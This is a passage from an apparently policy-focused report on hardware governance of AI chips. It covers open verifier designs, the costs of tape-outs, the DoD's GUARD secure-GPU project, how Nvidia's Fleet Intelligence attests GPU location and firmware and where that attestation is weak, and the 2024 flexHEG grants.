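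This makes sampling most useful against the supply chain attacks that worry Ansari most, and much less useful against a few special chips meant for one site. Sampling also works only if the scan can reveal the change. A verifier can be far slower than an AI chip, so a factory could make it with an older process whose larger features are easier to see.

Reconfigurable chips offer another safeguard. Petrie and Aarne note that the buyer can load different circuit layouts that do the same job. No one at the factory can then know which part of the chip will handle, say, the signing key, so it is harder to place a hidden circuit where it would matter.

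### Letting each side make its own verifier

Rival governments could avoid relying on one factory by each making verifiers from the same published design. OpenTitan's license already allows something like this, and Google notes that a company can buy the chip from a supplier or manufacture it itself. If the US and China each put a verifier in every device and accepted only certificates signed by both, neither government could forge a certificate alone, though either could block an accurate one.

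With three verifiers, two that agree can outvote the third. Petrie and Aarne suggest this arrangement, but warn that adding suppliers may give a compromised verifier more chances to sabotage the chip. In a treaty between two rivals, the choice of who makes the third verifier would also be very contentious.

A shared standard makes it easier to fit a verifier made by another country into a server. The server management module, which operators can already swap, follows a common specification called DC-SCM. The version in Nvidia's NVL72 rack is about 10 percent smaller than the standard but has the same electrical connections. In April 2026 engineers from AMD, Google and the firm 9elements presented a standard connector for adding a root of trust to these modules, and European researchers described a module built on Caliptra, according to CHIPS Alliance (2026).

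Some of the equipment can stay outside the device. A government can run its own landmarks and check signatures on ordinary computers that it bought or built itself. It has to trust foreign hardware only for the part next to the AI chip, so designers can reduce the problem by keeping that part as simple as possible.

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists issued a joint statement, quoted by Petrie and colleagues, calling for governments and scientists to coordinate against catastrophic risks from AI as they did against nuclear war. Building and testing a shared device would be a much bigger step than agreeing on that general aim. The open hardware projects could be a place to start, but the nine OpenTitan partners that lowRISC named are American, Taiwanese or European. Anyone can contribute code to Caliptra, but four American companies,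 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. A Chinese company could copy the design without having any say in its later development.

A joint project could begin without a treaty. Laboratories in the two countries could start with a blind trial in which each looks for alterations that the other has hidden in a batch of simple verifiers. Neither would have to reveal anything about its AI models.

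### Freezing a poor design

People who would stop at research worry that an early standard could lock the industry into a bad idea, and that a regulator might write it into law before anyone had seriously attacked it.

Caliptra shows the benefits and limits of revising a shared design. The project scheduled four releases between February 2024 and September 2025. Version 2.0 added circuits for signatures that should withstand quantum computers, and these now make up about a third of the logic in the full design (Kelly, 2025, *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*). Companies could not add those circuits to chips they had already manufactured with version 1.0.

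It makes sense to standardize different parts at different times. Engineers already understand signed messages, certificates and firmware fingerprints well, and competing mechanisms can share them. Nobody has publicly tested an enclosure for AI chips against a capable attacker, so a detailed standard for one would be a guess. For parts between these extremes, Google and AMD engineers offer a good model. They are using the space SPDM reserves for vendor-defined messages to try out their key method before it becomes part of the standard. Someone could test a location message in the same way.

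### Helping the attackers

A published design can also help attackers find weaknesses. For the logic and firmware, the counterargument is that a secure system should remain secure when everything except its keys is public, and that more readers find more mistakes. OpenTitan's experience only partly supports this. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested engineering and production chips for Google and lowRISC. Its laboratory specializes in methods such as measuring a chip's signals for leaks and disturbing its operation to cause errors. The tests found security vulnerabilities, according to the institute's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, and led to changes that will strengthen later versions, according to its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*.

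By then, the code had been public for years. Physical testing was still necessary, and lowRISC's chief executive said openness needed to be "paired with ruthless, independent testing". The laboratory was on the project's side and reported what it found, but a hostile one would have had access to the same code and kept its findings secret.

The objection is stronger for enclosures, because attackers have more of an advantage in physical security than in cryptography, as Petrie and Aarne explain. A drawing of the sensors in an enclosure could save a smuggler a lot of time, so an export rule might reasonably keep the drawing confidential.

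Keeping the design secret would achieve much less under a treaty. A government that agreed to put enclosures around its own chips would first want to examine the enclosures for remote triggers, and its engineers might later try to open them. The designers must assume that this attacker knows how the enclosure works, so its security can't depend on keeping the drawings secret.

### Standards work in 2026

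Industry groups are improving security components that governance features would also use. Early in the year, CHIPS Alliance's *Our Vision and Priorities for 2026* described OpenPRoT, an open firmware project for roots of trust, and plans to explore a program for certifying that products follow the Caliptra specification. An audit for use of the Caliptra name already exists. In the spring, Microsoft published the firmware and an outside audit of the security chip it puts in every new Azure server, so that customers and regulators could check them (*Enforcing trust and transparency*). It also proposed a working group to guide the chip's further development, including its hardware.

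None of these projects is a chip governance standard. The Caliptra sessions that CHIPS Alliance listed ahead of the industry's main open hardware conference in October cover identity, keys, firmware and certification, but not location checks, usage licenses or records of AI training. Some philanthropic money has gone toward the missing pieces. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), for example, recommended a $564,000 grant for a standards project at Earendil. But a startup can't get the large chipmakers to take part by itself. The American trade groups that asked Congress in 2025 for a standards review wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead it. That agency already runs the FIPS program with Canada, and it could convene Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies without a mandate, though a standard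 written by a US agency would do little to reassure Beijing.

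## The case for designs ready to manufacture

Once companies have agreed on a standard, engineers can design the circuits to the point where a chipmaker could include them in its next tape-out. They would then stop and keep the files until a mandate made them useful.

Preparing designs that are ready to manufacture would let engineers finish most of the slow work without changing anyone's computer. The slow work in chip design is largely verification, which means showing that a design does what it should before a factory makes it. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) estimate in *The EDA Primer*, a guide to chip design software, that verification takes up to 70 percent of the effort on some projects. A circuit that exists only as files can't cause an outage in a hospital, and foreign customers won't find it in the chips they buy. If governments later decided against the feature, the sponsors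 would lose only the money they had spent.

Critics could still object, as they do to prototypes, that a finished design makes a mandate easier to pass. But they could no longer say that the law would force companies to rush.

### What a finished design includes

Wong and colleagues divide chip development into 13 steps, from the first plan to volume production. Tape-out is the ninth, so a design ready to manufacture has completed the first eight.

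The work starts with verified circuits. Engineers describe the circuits in a specialized programming language, producing code called RTL. They then simulate the code on millions of random valid inputs and compare the results with a reference model. For a small block, they can also prove mathematically that a rule always holds, such as that no ordinary program can read the signing key. These proofs become impractical for large circuits that move a lot of data, which is a good reason to keep a governance feature small.

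Firmware comes next, and engineers can write it before the chip is made. They load the RTL into large arrays of reprogrammable chips, which imitate the new chip about 1,000 times faster than a software simulation can.

The factory also needs a test plan that covers how to sort good chips from bad ones and when to give each chip its keys. Testers usually want access to the chip's internals. Petrie and colleagues say that the processor in flexHEG must have no debugging logic that an attacker could exploit, so the plan must include closing that access before the chip ships.

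Engineers then integrate the block into one specific chip. They find a place for it in the layout, connect it to power and to the chip's clock, and check that every signal arrives on time and that the layout meets the factory's manufacturing rules.

A security evaluation is the hardest part to finish in advance. Reviewers can read the code, but they can't test whether a chip leaks its key through its power use until the chip has been made. Fraunhofer AISEC found vulnerabilities in manufactured OpenTitan chips years after the code became public. A ready design therefore needs at least a small batch of test chips. Many designers can share one production run to save money. Google used to pay for such runs for open designs, but Wong and colleagues report that it has withdrawn the funding.

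Test chips don't remove all the risk. According to Wong and colleagues, the first version of a new chip rarely goes into production, because engineers find faults in the real silicon and have to order new masks. Even a well-prepared feature might need correcting the first time a chipmaker builds it into a product.

### Why an outside design is not ready for Nvidia's chip

Chip companies routinely buy circuit designs from other companies. In most large chips, only 20 to 30 percent of the RTL is custom work, and the rest is older designs and licensed blocks. Some vendors sell blocks for encryption. A governance block from a nonprofit or government laboratory would be unusual only in its purpose.

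But the outside team can verify only how the block behaves by itself. Suppose it has designed a counter that records how many operations a chip performs. AI chips save energy by cutting power to idle regions. If the chipmaker put the counter in such a region, it could miss operations elsewhere on the chip, even if it had passed every test in isolation. Ruling this out requires testing the combined design, and only the chipmaker has all of it.

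The layout is another obstacle. It depends on the factory's process, which the factory describes in a design kit that customers receive under a nondisclosure agreement. The largest customers, such as Nvidia and AMD, can get early versions more than three years before production starts. Universities usually get limited versions many years after a process has matured. One of the few fully open kits is for a 130-nanometer process that is more than 20 years old, while AMD's latest AI chip uses 2- and 3-nanometer processes. An outside team can therefore give Nvidia good code, but probably not a layout for the process that Nvidia will use next.

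A governance block also has to be ready before the chipmaker freezes the RTL, because after that engineers can make only bug fixes that pass a strict review. Managers decide much earlier which blocks will be ready in time. A block that arrives a week after the freeze has to wait for a later chip, however polished it is.

This stage would be most useful if a chipmaker's own engineers fitted the block into a trial copy of a chip they are already designing. They could keep their trade secrets and publish only the test results.

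### Firmware, companion chips and circuits on the accelerator

How much work this involves depends on where the feature goes. The table compares four options, drawing mainly on Petrie and Aarne.

| Option | Security | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firmware on the AI chip's own small processors | Hard to tamper with signals inside the chip, but only as secure as the existing hardware | Engineering time, with no masks | Shortest, once the chipmaker agrees to sign it |
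| Replacement network card or management module | Outsiders can audit it more easily, but an attacker may be able to detach it or feed it false data | A new processor design plus a new card | Perhaps 2 to 4 years if integration goes smoothly |
| Separate companion chip beside the AI chip | Easier to audit than the AI chip, but someone could divert AI chips before they get their companions | A small chip with its own masks | About three years for a comparable defense project |
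| Circuits on the AI chip itself | Hardest to remove or deceive, and hardest for outsiders to inspect | Small in silicon, but a fault could force new masks for the whole chip | 1 to 4 years to reach all the leading designs |

Firmware could support more capable governance features than its low cost suggests. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU for tasks such as security and power management. One of them has access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers, so a governance feature running there could monitor much of the chip's activity without any new circuits.

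The weakness is in how the chip checks at startup that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. An attacker with physical access can replace the firmware and then disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment of the check, so that the chip accepts the replacement. Designers can defend against this by having the chip repeat the check several times, but they need to do it before tape-out because firmware can't add the protection later.

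Petrie and colleagues prefer a companion chip for flexHEG because it is easier to audit, disrupts the chipmaker's own design less, and can serve several kinds of AI chip. But a thief who intercepts AI chips on the way to assembly gets chips with no restrictions. The designers could prevent this by pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that the AI chip won't run without its own companion, but the chipmaker would then have to add a lock to the AI chip.

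If the feature is part of the main chip's circuits, a thief can't get AI chips that lack it. Building it in also allows flexHEG's strictest response to tampering, which is microscopic fuses that ruin the chip. A retrofit would have to use something cruder, such as capacitors that send a damaging voltage into the chip.

These options can support each other. Firmware could cover the chips already in data centers while a companion chip is tested, and the main chip might eventually need only the small lock. If a government can finish only one design in advance, the companion chip would give it the most independence from chipmakers, while circuits on the main chip would give it the most security.

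### What a tape-out costs

The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that a fairly large 2-nanometer chip costs $725 million to develop, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) gives the same total, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, so both reports may rely on the same estimate. Wong and colleagues give only rough figures of hundreds of millions of dollars for a new design and tens of millions for a single set of advanced masks.

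At TrendForce's reported price of $30,000 per wafer, a square millimeter of chip costs less than a dollar. A governance feature as small as Caliptra would add almost nothing to the price of a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

A chipmaker would worry most about delay. If a fault in the governance block forced a new set of masks, the company would pay tens of millions of dollars and lose months. Wong and colleagues estimate that even a three-month delay can cost billions in the current market. A chipmaker could reduce the risk by designing the chip to work normally when the block fails. But an owner could then disable the block by breaking it, which would make it useless for enforcement, so this design suits location checks and reports better than off-switches.

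Companion chips are far cheaper. A close comparison is ARC-V, a security processor that Idaho Scientific is developing for the US Department of Defense (DoD). It is a chiplet, a small piece of silicon that goes into the same package as other chips. DoD's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* lists it at $7.8 million over three years. The first year goes to circuit design and a demonstration on reprogrammable chips. 3D InCites' *SWAP Hub Earns DoW Year 2 Award Investment from NSTXL* (2026) puts the whole program at $12.5 million.

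A more demanding chip can cost several times as much. Northrop Grumman, a defense contractor, has an Air Force contract worth almost $60 million to develop, make and demonstrate a radio chip with built-in security, according to Defence Blog's *Northrop awarded Veyron chip R&D deal*. The two projects suggest a cost of roughly $10 million to $60 million, or about 1 to 8 percent of the estimate for a large 2-nanometer chip. This is only a rough guide, because both are defense contracts and the published descriptions don't include the manufacturing process for either chip.

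Petrie and Aarne's labor estimate is consistent with the lower end. They expect designing an open guarantee processor to take 10 to 40 person-years. If each engineer cost $400,000 a year, that would be $4 million to $16 million before any manufacturing. They suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million for a complete flexHEG that works with leading AI chips, including a tamper-evident enclosure and software to check the rules.

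An older manufacturing process would keep the cost down, but it doesn't suit every feature. A chip that only signs location messages has little to compute. The guarantee processor might have to encrypt traffic at 800 gigabits per second, which takes more demanding circuits and probably a newer process.

### The Defense Department's secure GPU

Most of the money for nearly finished security hardware comes from organizations that, like Caliptra's founders, want to protect their own machines. The US military's GUARD project applies the same idea to GPUs.

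GUARD aims to produce a small, secure GPU module for use near the battlefield, where an enemy might capture the equipment. DoD's description lists it at $4.8 million, and Northrop Grumman leads the project. The team pairs commercial Nvidia GPUs with separate security hardware that DoD calls a "root of security". This hardware protects stored data and checks that its surroundings are safe before letting the GPU handle critical information. The University of Maryland looks for vulnerabilities, including keys that might leak during startup, and the research organization Battelle models possible attacks.

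GUARD is still at the prototype stage. DoD expected it to progress from level 2 or 3 to level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Level 5 usually means that the parts work together in realistic conditions, which is well short of a product. In April 2026 the program that funds GUARD announced more than $200 million for a second year of work on 26 projects that had shown strong potential, according to NSTXL's *Microelectronics Commons Project Year 2 Awards Announced* (2026). MMEC (2026), the Ohio consortium that oversees GUARD, named it among the recipients of its $44.5 million share but did not say how much it would get. In August, MMEC's *GPU Unified Architecture for Resilient Defense (GUARD)* (2026) still described a prototype under development, with Nvidia as a technical consultant.

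GUARD is meant to stop outsiders from stealing the GPU owner's data or interfering with the owner's programs. It doesn't report to anyone else what the GPU has computed or where it is, so a regulator could not use it to check whether a company had obeyed a rule.

Some of the engineering would still carry over. GUARD's security hardware already has to control whether the GPU may proceed. If a regulator held the keys, much the same arrangement could enforce a license. The GUARD team also has to solve practical problems that would arise with a companion chip for governance, such as attaching security hardware to a GPU whose internal design belongs to Nvidia. A governance project could learn from the team's results if the military is willing to publish them.

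### How quickly a finished design goes out of date

The strongest objection to finishing designs early is that chips change quickly. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) puts the normal design time for a custom chip at one and a half to two years. OpenAI says it and the chip company Broadcom took the Jalapeño processor from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly with help from OpenAI's own models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months because they start from the hiring of the first engineers. By either count, a layout designed for this year's chip could be obsolete before a legislature finishes debating a bill.

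Shorter design cycles also help preparation, because a finished block doesn't have to wait as long for a new chip that could include it. And if AI models can speed up the design of a whole chip, they could probably also speed up moving a small block to a new process. Somebody would still have to pay for that work every generation, so a government that funded a design once and then shelved it would soon have little more than a good prototype.

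Companion chips can last longer, depending on what they do. A chip that signs messages can sit on the server management module, which connects the same way in many servers. But a chip that carries all of the server's network traffic has to get faster whenever the network does. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to handle 800 gigabits per second, with a clear path to 1,600.

For circuits on the main chip, the best remedy is a recurring design slot, a small area that the chipmaker reserves in every generation with the same connections to the rest of the chip. Engineers could then reuse the RTL, the firmware and most of the tests, and redo only the layout and the final checks. Roots of trust already work much like this, and the second processor in Caliptra 2.0 could be such a slot for simple governance functions.

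Governance features might also be built into memory. All the leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, and Petrie and Aarne report that its main makers, including Samsung, are trying to add small processors to it. A governance feature in the memory could access a chip's data directly and would be easier to transfer between different AI chips than a feature built into one of them. This is still speculative, because the memory in current AI chips has little or no programmable computing ability.

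### What would make a chipmaker cooperate

A slot is reserved only if a chipmaker agrees to it, and without a mandate the company has little to gain. Wong and colleagues say the industry can't hire verification engineers fast enough. Every engineer who tests a dormant governance block is unavailable to work on products that earn revenue.

A large customer can change that calculation. Nvidia advises GUARD, and the US military wants secure GPUs for its own use. A government could pay a chipmaker to try integrating a location check and publish the test results. This would take some engineering time but wouldn't commit the company to anything further. Nvidia might agree if it thought a law was likely and wanted to influence the design. It might also refuse for fear of giving Congress proof that the feature is practical.

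Besides chipmakers, possible partners include Broadcom and cloud companies that design their own chips. Broadcom designs chips for several companies and, according to Shilov, reuses blocks of logic across their designs. If a governance block became part of its library, any of those customers could choose it without starting from scratch. The cloud companies could also add such a block to their own designs without anyone's permission.

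If none of these companies agreed, outsiders could still finish a companion chip, its firmware and an open version of the on-chip block. These would be useful, especially for location checks and signed reports. But outsiders could not finish the integration with Nvidia's next GPU, and would learn how much work remained only after a mandate forced Nvidia to start.

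## The case for features in chips already on sale

A government can use a governance feature on the day a law takes effect only if the chips in data centers already have it. Supporters therefore want chipmakers to ship chips with these features now, even if the features stay switched off.

As sales grow, each month of delay adds more computing power that would need a retrofit to get the feature. If the computing power sold each quarter kept doubling every nine months, the chips sold in the next nine months would have about as much computing power as all the chips sold before them.

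Running a feature on many chips also exposes faults that a laboratory would miss. Suppose a chip's self-check fails by mistake once in 100,000 tries. A laboratory that tested 24 chips every day for a month would run 720 checks and have less than a 1 percent chance of seeing the fault. A company that checked 100,000 chips daily would see it about once a day.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data center GPUs, is the closest thing to a governance feature already in use in AI chips. Nvidia introduced it to help customers keep their machines running, but within a year the company was telling some of them they would have to use it to show where their chips were.

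### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, four months after it rejected kill switches but endorsed monitoring that customers choose. It called the service "opt-in" and "customer-installed", listed uses such as finding overheated machines and failing parts, and repeated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the service could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

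Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026, after the cloud companies Lambda and IREN had tried an early version. Nvidia promoted its inventory of a customer's GPUs, alerts about their health, and checks for firmware tampering, but did not mention export controls.

In November, Nvidia also began describing the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning non-US companies that specialize in renting out GPUs.

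Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Bloomberg called Nvidia's wider compliance overhaul a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls. No law required the tracking, but Nvidia was under pressure. The Commerce Department had just tightened its rules on remote access to chips, and Jensen Huang, whom the board had reinstated as chief executive a week earlier, was about to face questions in Congress.

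The requirement's effect depends on details that Nvidia left out. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover, or what would happen to a company that refused, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It also did not say whether BIS would see the data outside audits.

Nvidia could presumably punish a refusal by withholding future chips. That would be a serious threat to a growing cloud company that needs every new generation, but would mean little to a shell company that buys one batch and disappears, like the one that reportedly sent 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China. According to a smuggling researcher cited in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching their user. It is unclear whether the requirement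 would still apply as the chips change hands.

### How Fleet Intelligence checks a chip

The service combines ordinary monitoring with attestation.

1. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server and enrolls the server. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide tells operators to do this with full administrator rights.
2. The agent describes the machine once, and again if something changes. It also takes regular readings, such as power use, temperature and errors, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service.
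3. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and settings. The GPU signs them with a key that depends on Nvidia's root of trust.
4. The agent sends the signed measurements to a separate Nvidia service. That service compares them with the expected values, which Nvidia generates when it builds the GPU's startup firmware.
5. The checking service returns a pass or a fail. The operator sees the result on a dashboard and can download a report.

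Fleet Intelligence repeats the signed check every day, or whenever the operator asks. A pass means that a genuine Nvidia GPU responded and that its firmware matches a version Nvidia approved. An operator couldn't fake a pass without extracting the chip's key.

The regular readings are weaker evidence. Nvidia describes signatures only for the firmware measurements, and the operator controls the server that the agent runs on. A dishonest operator could presumably alter the power or temperature figures before they leave the site.

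Nvidia published the agent's code under an open-source license, according to the code's documentation (Nvidia 2026). Operators can also have the agent write its output to their own disk to see what it collects. Both reasonably answer the fear that the agent itself is spyware, but neither lets anyone inspect the chip or Nvidia's cloud service.

PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia's software estimates roughly where a chip is, using security features already in the chip and the time its messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. The ping-based checks on the H100 also estimate location from delay. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* adds that Nvidia uses the server's readings as well.

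The tool's usefulness against smugglers depends on how its location estimate and signed check fit together, which Nvidia's May description of the service does not explain. In a proper ping-based check, the timed reply carries the chip's signature, so the delay belongs to that chip. If Fleet Intelligence instead timed ordinary messages from the server and collected the signature separately, an operator could pass both checks by answering the timed messages from a computer in Singapore and forwarding the signature request to a GPU in Shenzhen. Outside engineers could look for this weakness in the agent's code, but they would also need to know what Nvidia's servers do with the replies.

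### Which chips can sign

| Generation | Examples | Monitoring | Signed firmware check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, GB200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Nvidia's newest GPUs | Yes | Yes |

Hopper chips can also sign, as the location prototype on the H100 showed, but they do so in Confidential Computing mode. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence's attestation is for machines not running in that mode, and it starts with Blackwell. New firmware might extend it to Hopper, but Nvidia has not announced any.

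This gap matters because smugglers already deal in Hopper chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation brief supporting the bill, cites H100s advertised on Douyin, China's version of TikTok. An auditor who asked about an H100 would get only the agent's unsigned report. In principle, an operator could edit the open-source agent so that it kept reporting a chip after it had left the country.

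Nvidia might require neoclouds to enroll their Hopper servers anyway. The tool would then produce records for those chips that look much like Blackwell records but are far easier to forge, so auditors would need to see which records were signed.

### What 100,000 GPUs can show

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 1 percent of the AI chips it had shipped by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A stricter measure, the share of computing power covered, can't be calculated because Nvidia has not published which types of chips are enrolled. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times as many as the tool monitors.

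Even so, 100,000 GPUs are a far larger trial than any prototype has had. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argued that real-time location tracking was "simply not feasible at scale", partly because chips sit inside servers in complicated data centers. Fleet Intelligence undermines that claim, at least for operators who cooperate. It also offers a way around the catch-22 the trade groups created by asking for proof at global scale before any mandate. Nvidia's customers supplied some of that proof voluntarily, to learn when their machines were about to fail.

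Scale has probably improved the software too. Nvidia built the service on its experience running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud, and says it adds health checks as it learns from them. It has replaced the agent version it published in March 2026. But Nvidia's May post gives no rate of failed or mistaken integrity checks. Without that rate, a regulator can't tell whether a failed check usually means tampering, a botched update or a bug.

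A large trial among cooperative customers also can't show how often cheating succeeds. Before November, most enrolled customers had volunteered, and smugglers had no reason to. The requirement may bring in some operators with a motive to cheat, but the dashboard would show a successful forgery as a pass.

Nvidia plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to confirm that products are where they should be. On these visits, its staff could compare the serial numbers in the racks with those in the tool's records. If they picked enrolled sites at random and published the mismatches, outsiders would learn how far to trust the records. Independent inspectors would be more convincing than Nvidia's staff, because a high mismatch rate would embarrass the company.

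### What an operator can still hide

Fleet Intelligence shows only enrolled machines. Nvidia's *User Interface Guide* describes a view of "all hosts with GPUs enrolled", so if a company bought 1,200 GPUs and enrolled 1,000, the other 200 would be missing from its dashboard. Someone with a complete list of the company's purchases would have to notice the difference. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research center at Georgetown University, recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even when the chip changes hands several times. BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party could take that role.

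Ping-based checks give only a coarse location. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News, which took the figure from another outlet. Supporters of the Chip Security Act estimate lower accuracy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says about 50 miles, and the Foundation for American Innovation gives a median of about 60. These figures describe the method in general, so Nvidia's own tool may be more or less accurate.

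An export rule can tolerate some error in a chip's estimated location. A 20-mile error could place a Singapore server across the strait in Malaysia, and would make it impossible to tell apart two data centers in the same suburb, but even a 60-mile error would not confuse Singapore with Guangzhou. Deliberate deception is the larger danger. Voltgrid News relays a warning that a well-funded adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

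A chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Avellar and Grunewald separate three tasks: verifying where a chip is, who has access to it, and what they use it for. Fleet Intelligence addresses the first. A neocloud in Malaysia could pass every check while renting its whole cluster to a Chinese company, and the readings would show that the GPUs were busy but not who the customer was. This weakness matters especially for neoclouds because their business is renting out chips.

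Finally, Nvidia checks the chips that it makes and sells. It vouches for their keys, publishes the expected firmware values, operates the checking service and earns money from the customers it checks. A customer who wants another company to do the checking can't fully avoid Nvidia. Intel's *GPU attestation* documentation explains that even a verifier running on the customer's own machine gets its reference values, and the status of each chip's certificate, from Nvidia.

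CSET wants a BIS-certified third party to run the servers for ping-based checks, to avoid this conflict of interest. That would clearly improve the timing part of the check. Nvidia would still decide which firmware counts as approved, which is hard to avoid because only Nvidia knows what its firmware should contain. For now, a foreign government that distrusts both Nvidia and Washington has little reason to accept the results.

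CSET's researchers tested whether five broad kinds of method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Inventory tools failed at least the security criterion. Fleet Intelligence is an inventory tool with a delay-based location estimate added, so whether it would pass depends largely on how firmly Nvidia has tied that estimate to the chip's signature.

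CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in none of them did inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did. CSET still recommends inspections for following up suspicious results, and it would let companies try different methods before BIS chose one. This favors deploying simple checks early, because companies would be testing them on real fleets while the rules were still flexible.

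### The effect on customers

Nvidia's critics in Congress and Beijing could both cite this history. The tool went from optional to compulsory for some customers in less than a year. People who feared that voluntary monitoring would lead to required monitoring now have an example, and it came from the company that had defended such software mainly on the grounds that customers controlled it.

Fleet Intelligence is still much weaker than a kill switch. It only reads data, so Nvidia could not use it to turn off chips it found in China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out when the service was new. Nvidia might be able to work out how the chips got there, though. The service's records could also come to show whether a chip is training AI. Researchers have recognized AI training from a chip's power use, and Fleet Intelligence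 already collects power readings, but they are less trustworthy than readings from an inspector's own sensor.

Buyers' reactions are only beginning to appear. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the new US rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers and risked "vilifying an entire region". He did not make that complaint about Fleet Intelligence, and said his company would adopt it if that helped customers get approval. He is only one American seller, so sales to neoclouds in Asia over the next year will be a better test of the trade groups' prediction that Chinese chipmakers will win customers by advertising "tracking-free" products.

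### Whether ordinary security features are enough

Supporters of deploying features early can point to how quickly Nvidia adapted its tool to a new use. Blackwell chips shipped with keys and a way to sign measurements. When Nvidia wanted to show regulators where its products were, it could rely on chips customers had already installed and an agent already running on some of their servers. Without the signing hardware, Nvidia would have had to wait for another chip generation or accept unsigned reports, as it does for Hopper.

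The same history also supports the view that special governance features are unnecessary for now. Nvidia developed attestation for customers who wanted to protect their data and check their machines. Nobody had to persuade it to add a circuit for export enforcement. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argued in May 2025 that existing chips already had the hardware for location checks, which would need only a firmware update and fewer than 500 landmark servers for good accuracy worldwide. Petrie, the flexHEG researcher, who once worked on firmware at Intel, told the magazine he didn't expect the update to be much work for Nvidia.

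Ordinary security features seem to be enough for the current purpose of Nvidia's tool, which is to let cooperative companies show roughly where their chips are. A government that wanted only this could ask chipmakers to include signing in every new model, make it work without a special mode, and let independent servers time the replies. Customers have their own reasons to want most of these features, so chipmakers would give up little by agreeing.

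Other governance features lack this head start. Trustworthy metering would need more than the H100's debugging counters, and licensing and bandwidth limits would restrict customers without benefiting them. Fleet Intelligence is no evidence that the market will supply these features, so a government that wants them deployed would have to pay for them or require them.

Fleet Intelligence is also poor evidence for shipping those features now, because Nvidia can revise its software agent every few weeks but can't revise a flawed counter or off-switch built into a chip's circuits. Attestation already carries some of this risk. If an attacker found a cheap way to extract keys from Blackwell chips, every Blackwell would have the same weakness. Nvidia could revoke the certificate of a chip whose key had leaked, so that verifiers would reject it, but only after somebody had discovered the theft.

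## What the stages cost and who has paid since 2024

Three donors funded the largest published set of grants for AI chip governance features, totaling $4.1 million in late 2024, enough to buy about 140 AI chips at $30,000 each. Governments have spent far more on related problems, such as securing supply chains and protecting military hardware. Nvidia has paid for the feature that customers use most, but that spending can't be separated from the rest of its engineering budget.

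Published sums can be misread because grants, offers and estimates can look alike in a headline. Donors may never award the money they offer, and a grant may cover much less than the full cost of the work.

### The 2024 flexHEG round

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds for wealthy donors, invited proposals for flexHEG, the sealed chip enclosure with a processor that checks rules. It expected to distribute $1 million to $4 million and wanted convincing prototypes within 12 months. Components were to move from level 2–4 to level 6–7 on the nine-level readiness scale, where a level 7 prototype usually works in its real setting. The target was ambitious, since the US military's GUARD project had a budget of $4.8 million for one team and aimed only for level 5.

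The call also welcomed designs on paper, attempts to break components and challenges to the whole idea. Grantees had to publish their work under open licenses by default, but could withhold details that would help someone defeat tamper evidence. The fund was willing to pay extra for finishing early. Only companies and individuals in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia could apply, which ruled out Chinese chip companies even though flexHEG is supposed to win the trust of rival governments.

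The Survival and Flourishing Fund ended up recommending slightly more than its upper estimate:

- Earendil: $1,342,000, of which $778,000 was for its Security Layers Project and $564,000 for its Standards Infrastructure Project
- Amodo Design: $1,229,000
- University of Southern California: $512,000
- TamperSec: $461,000
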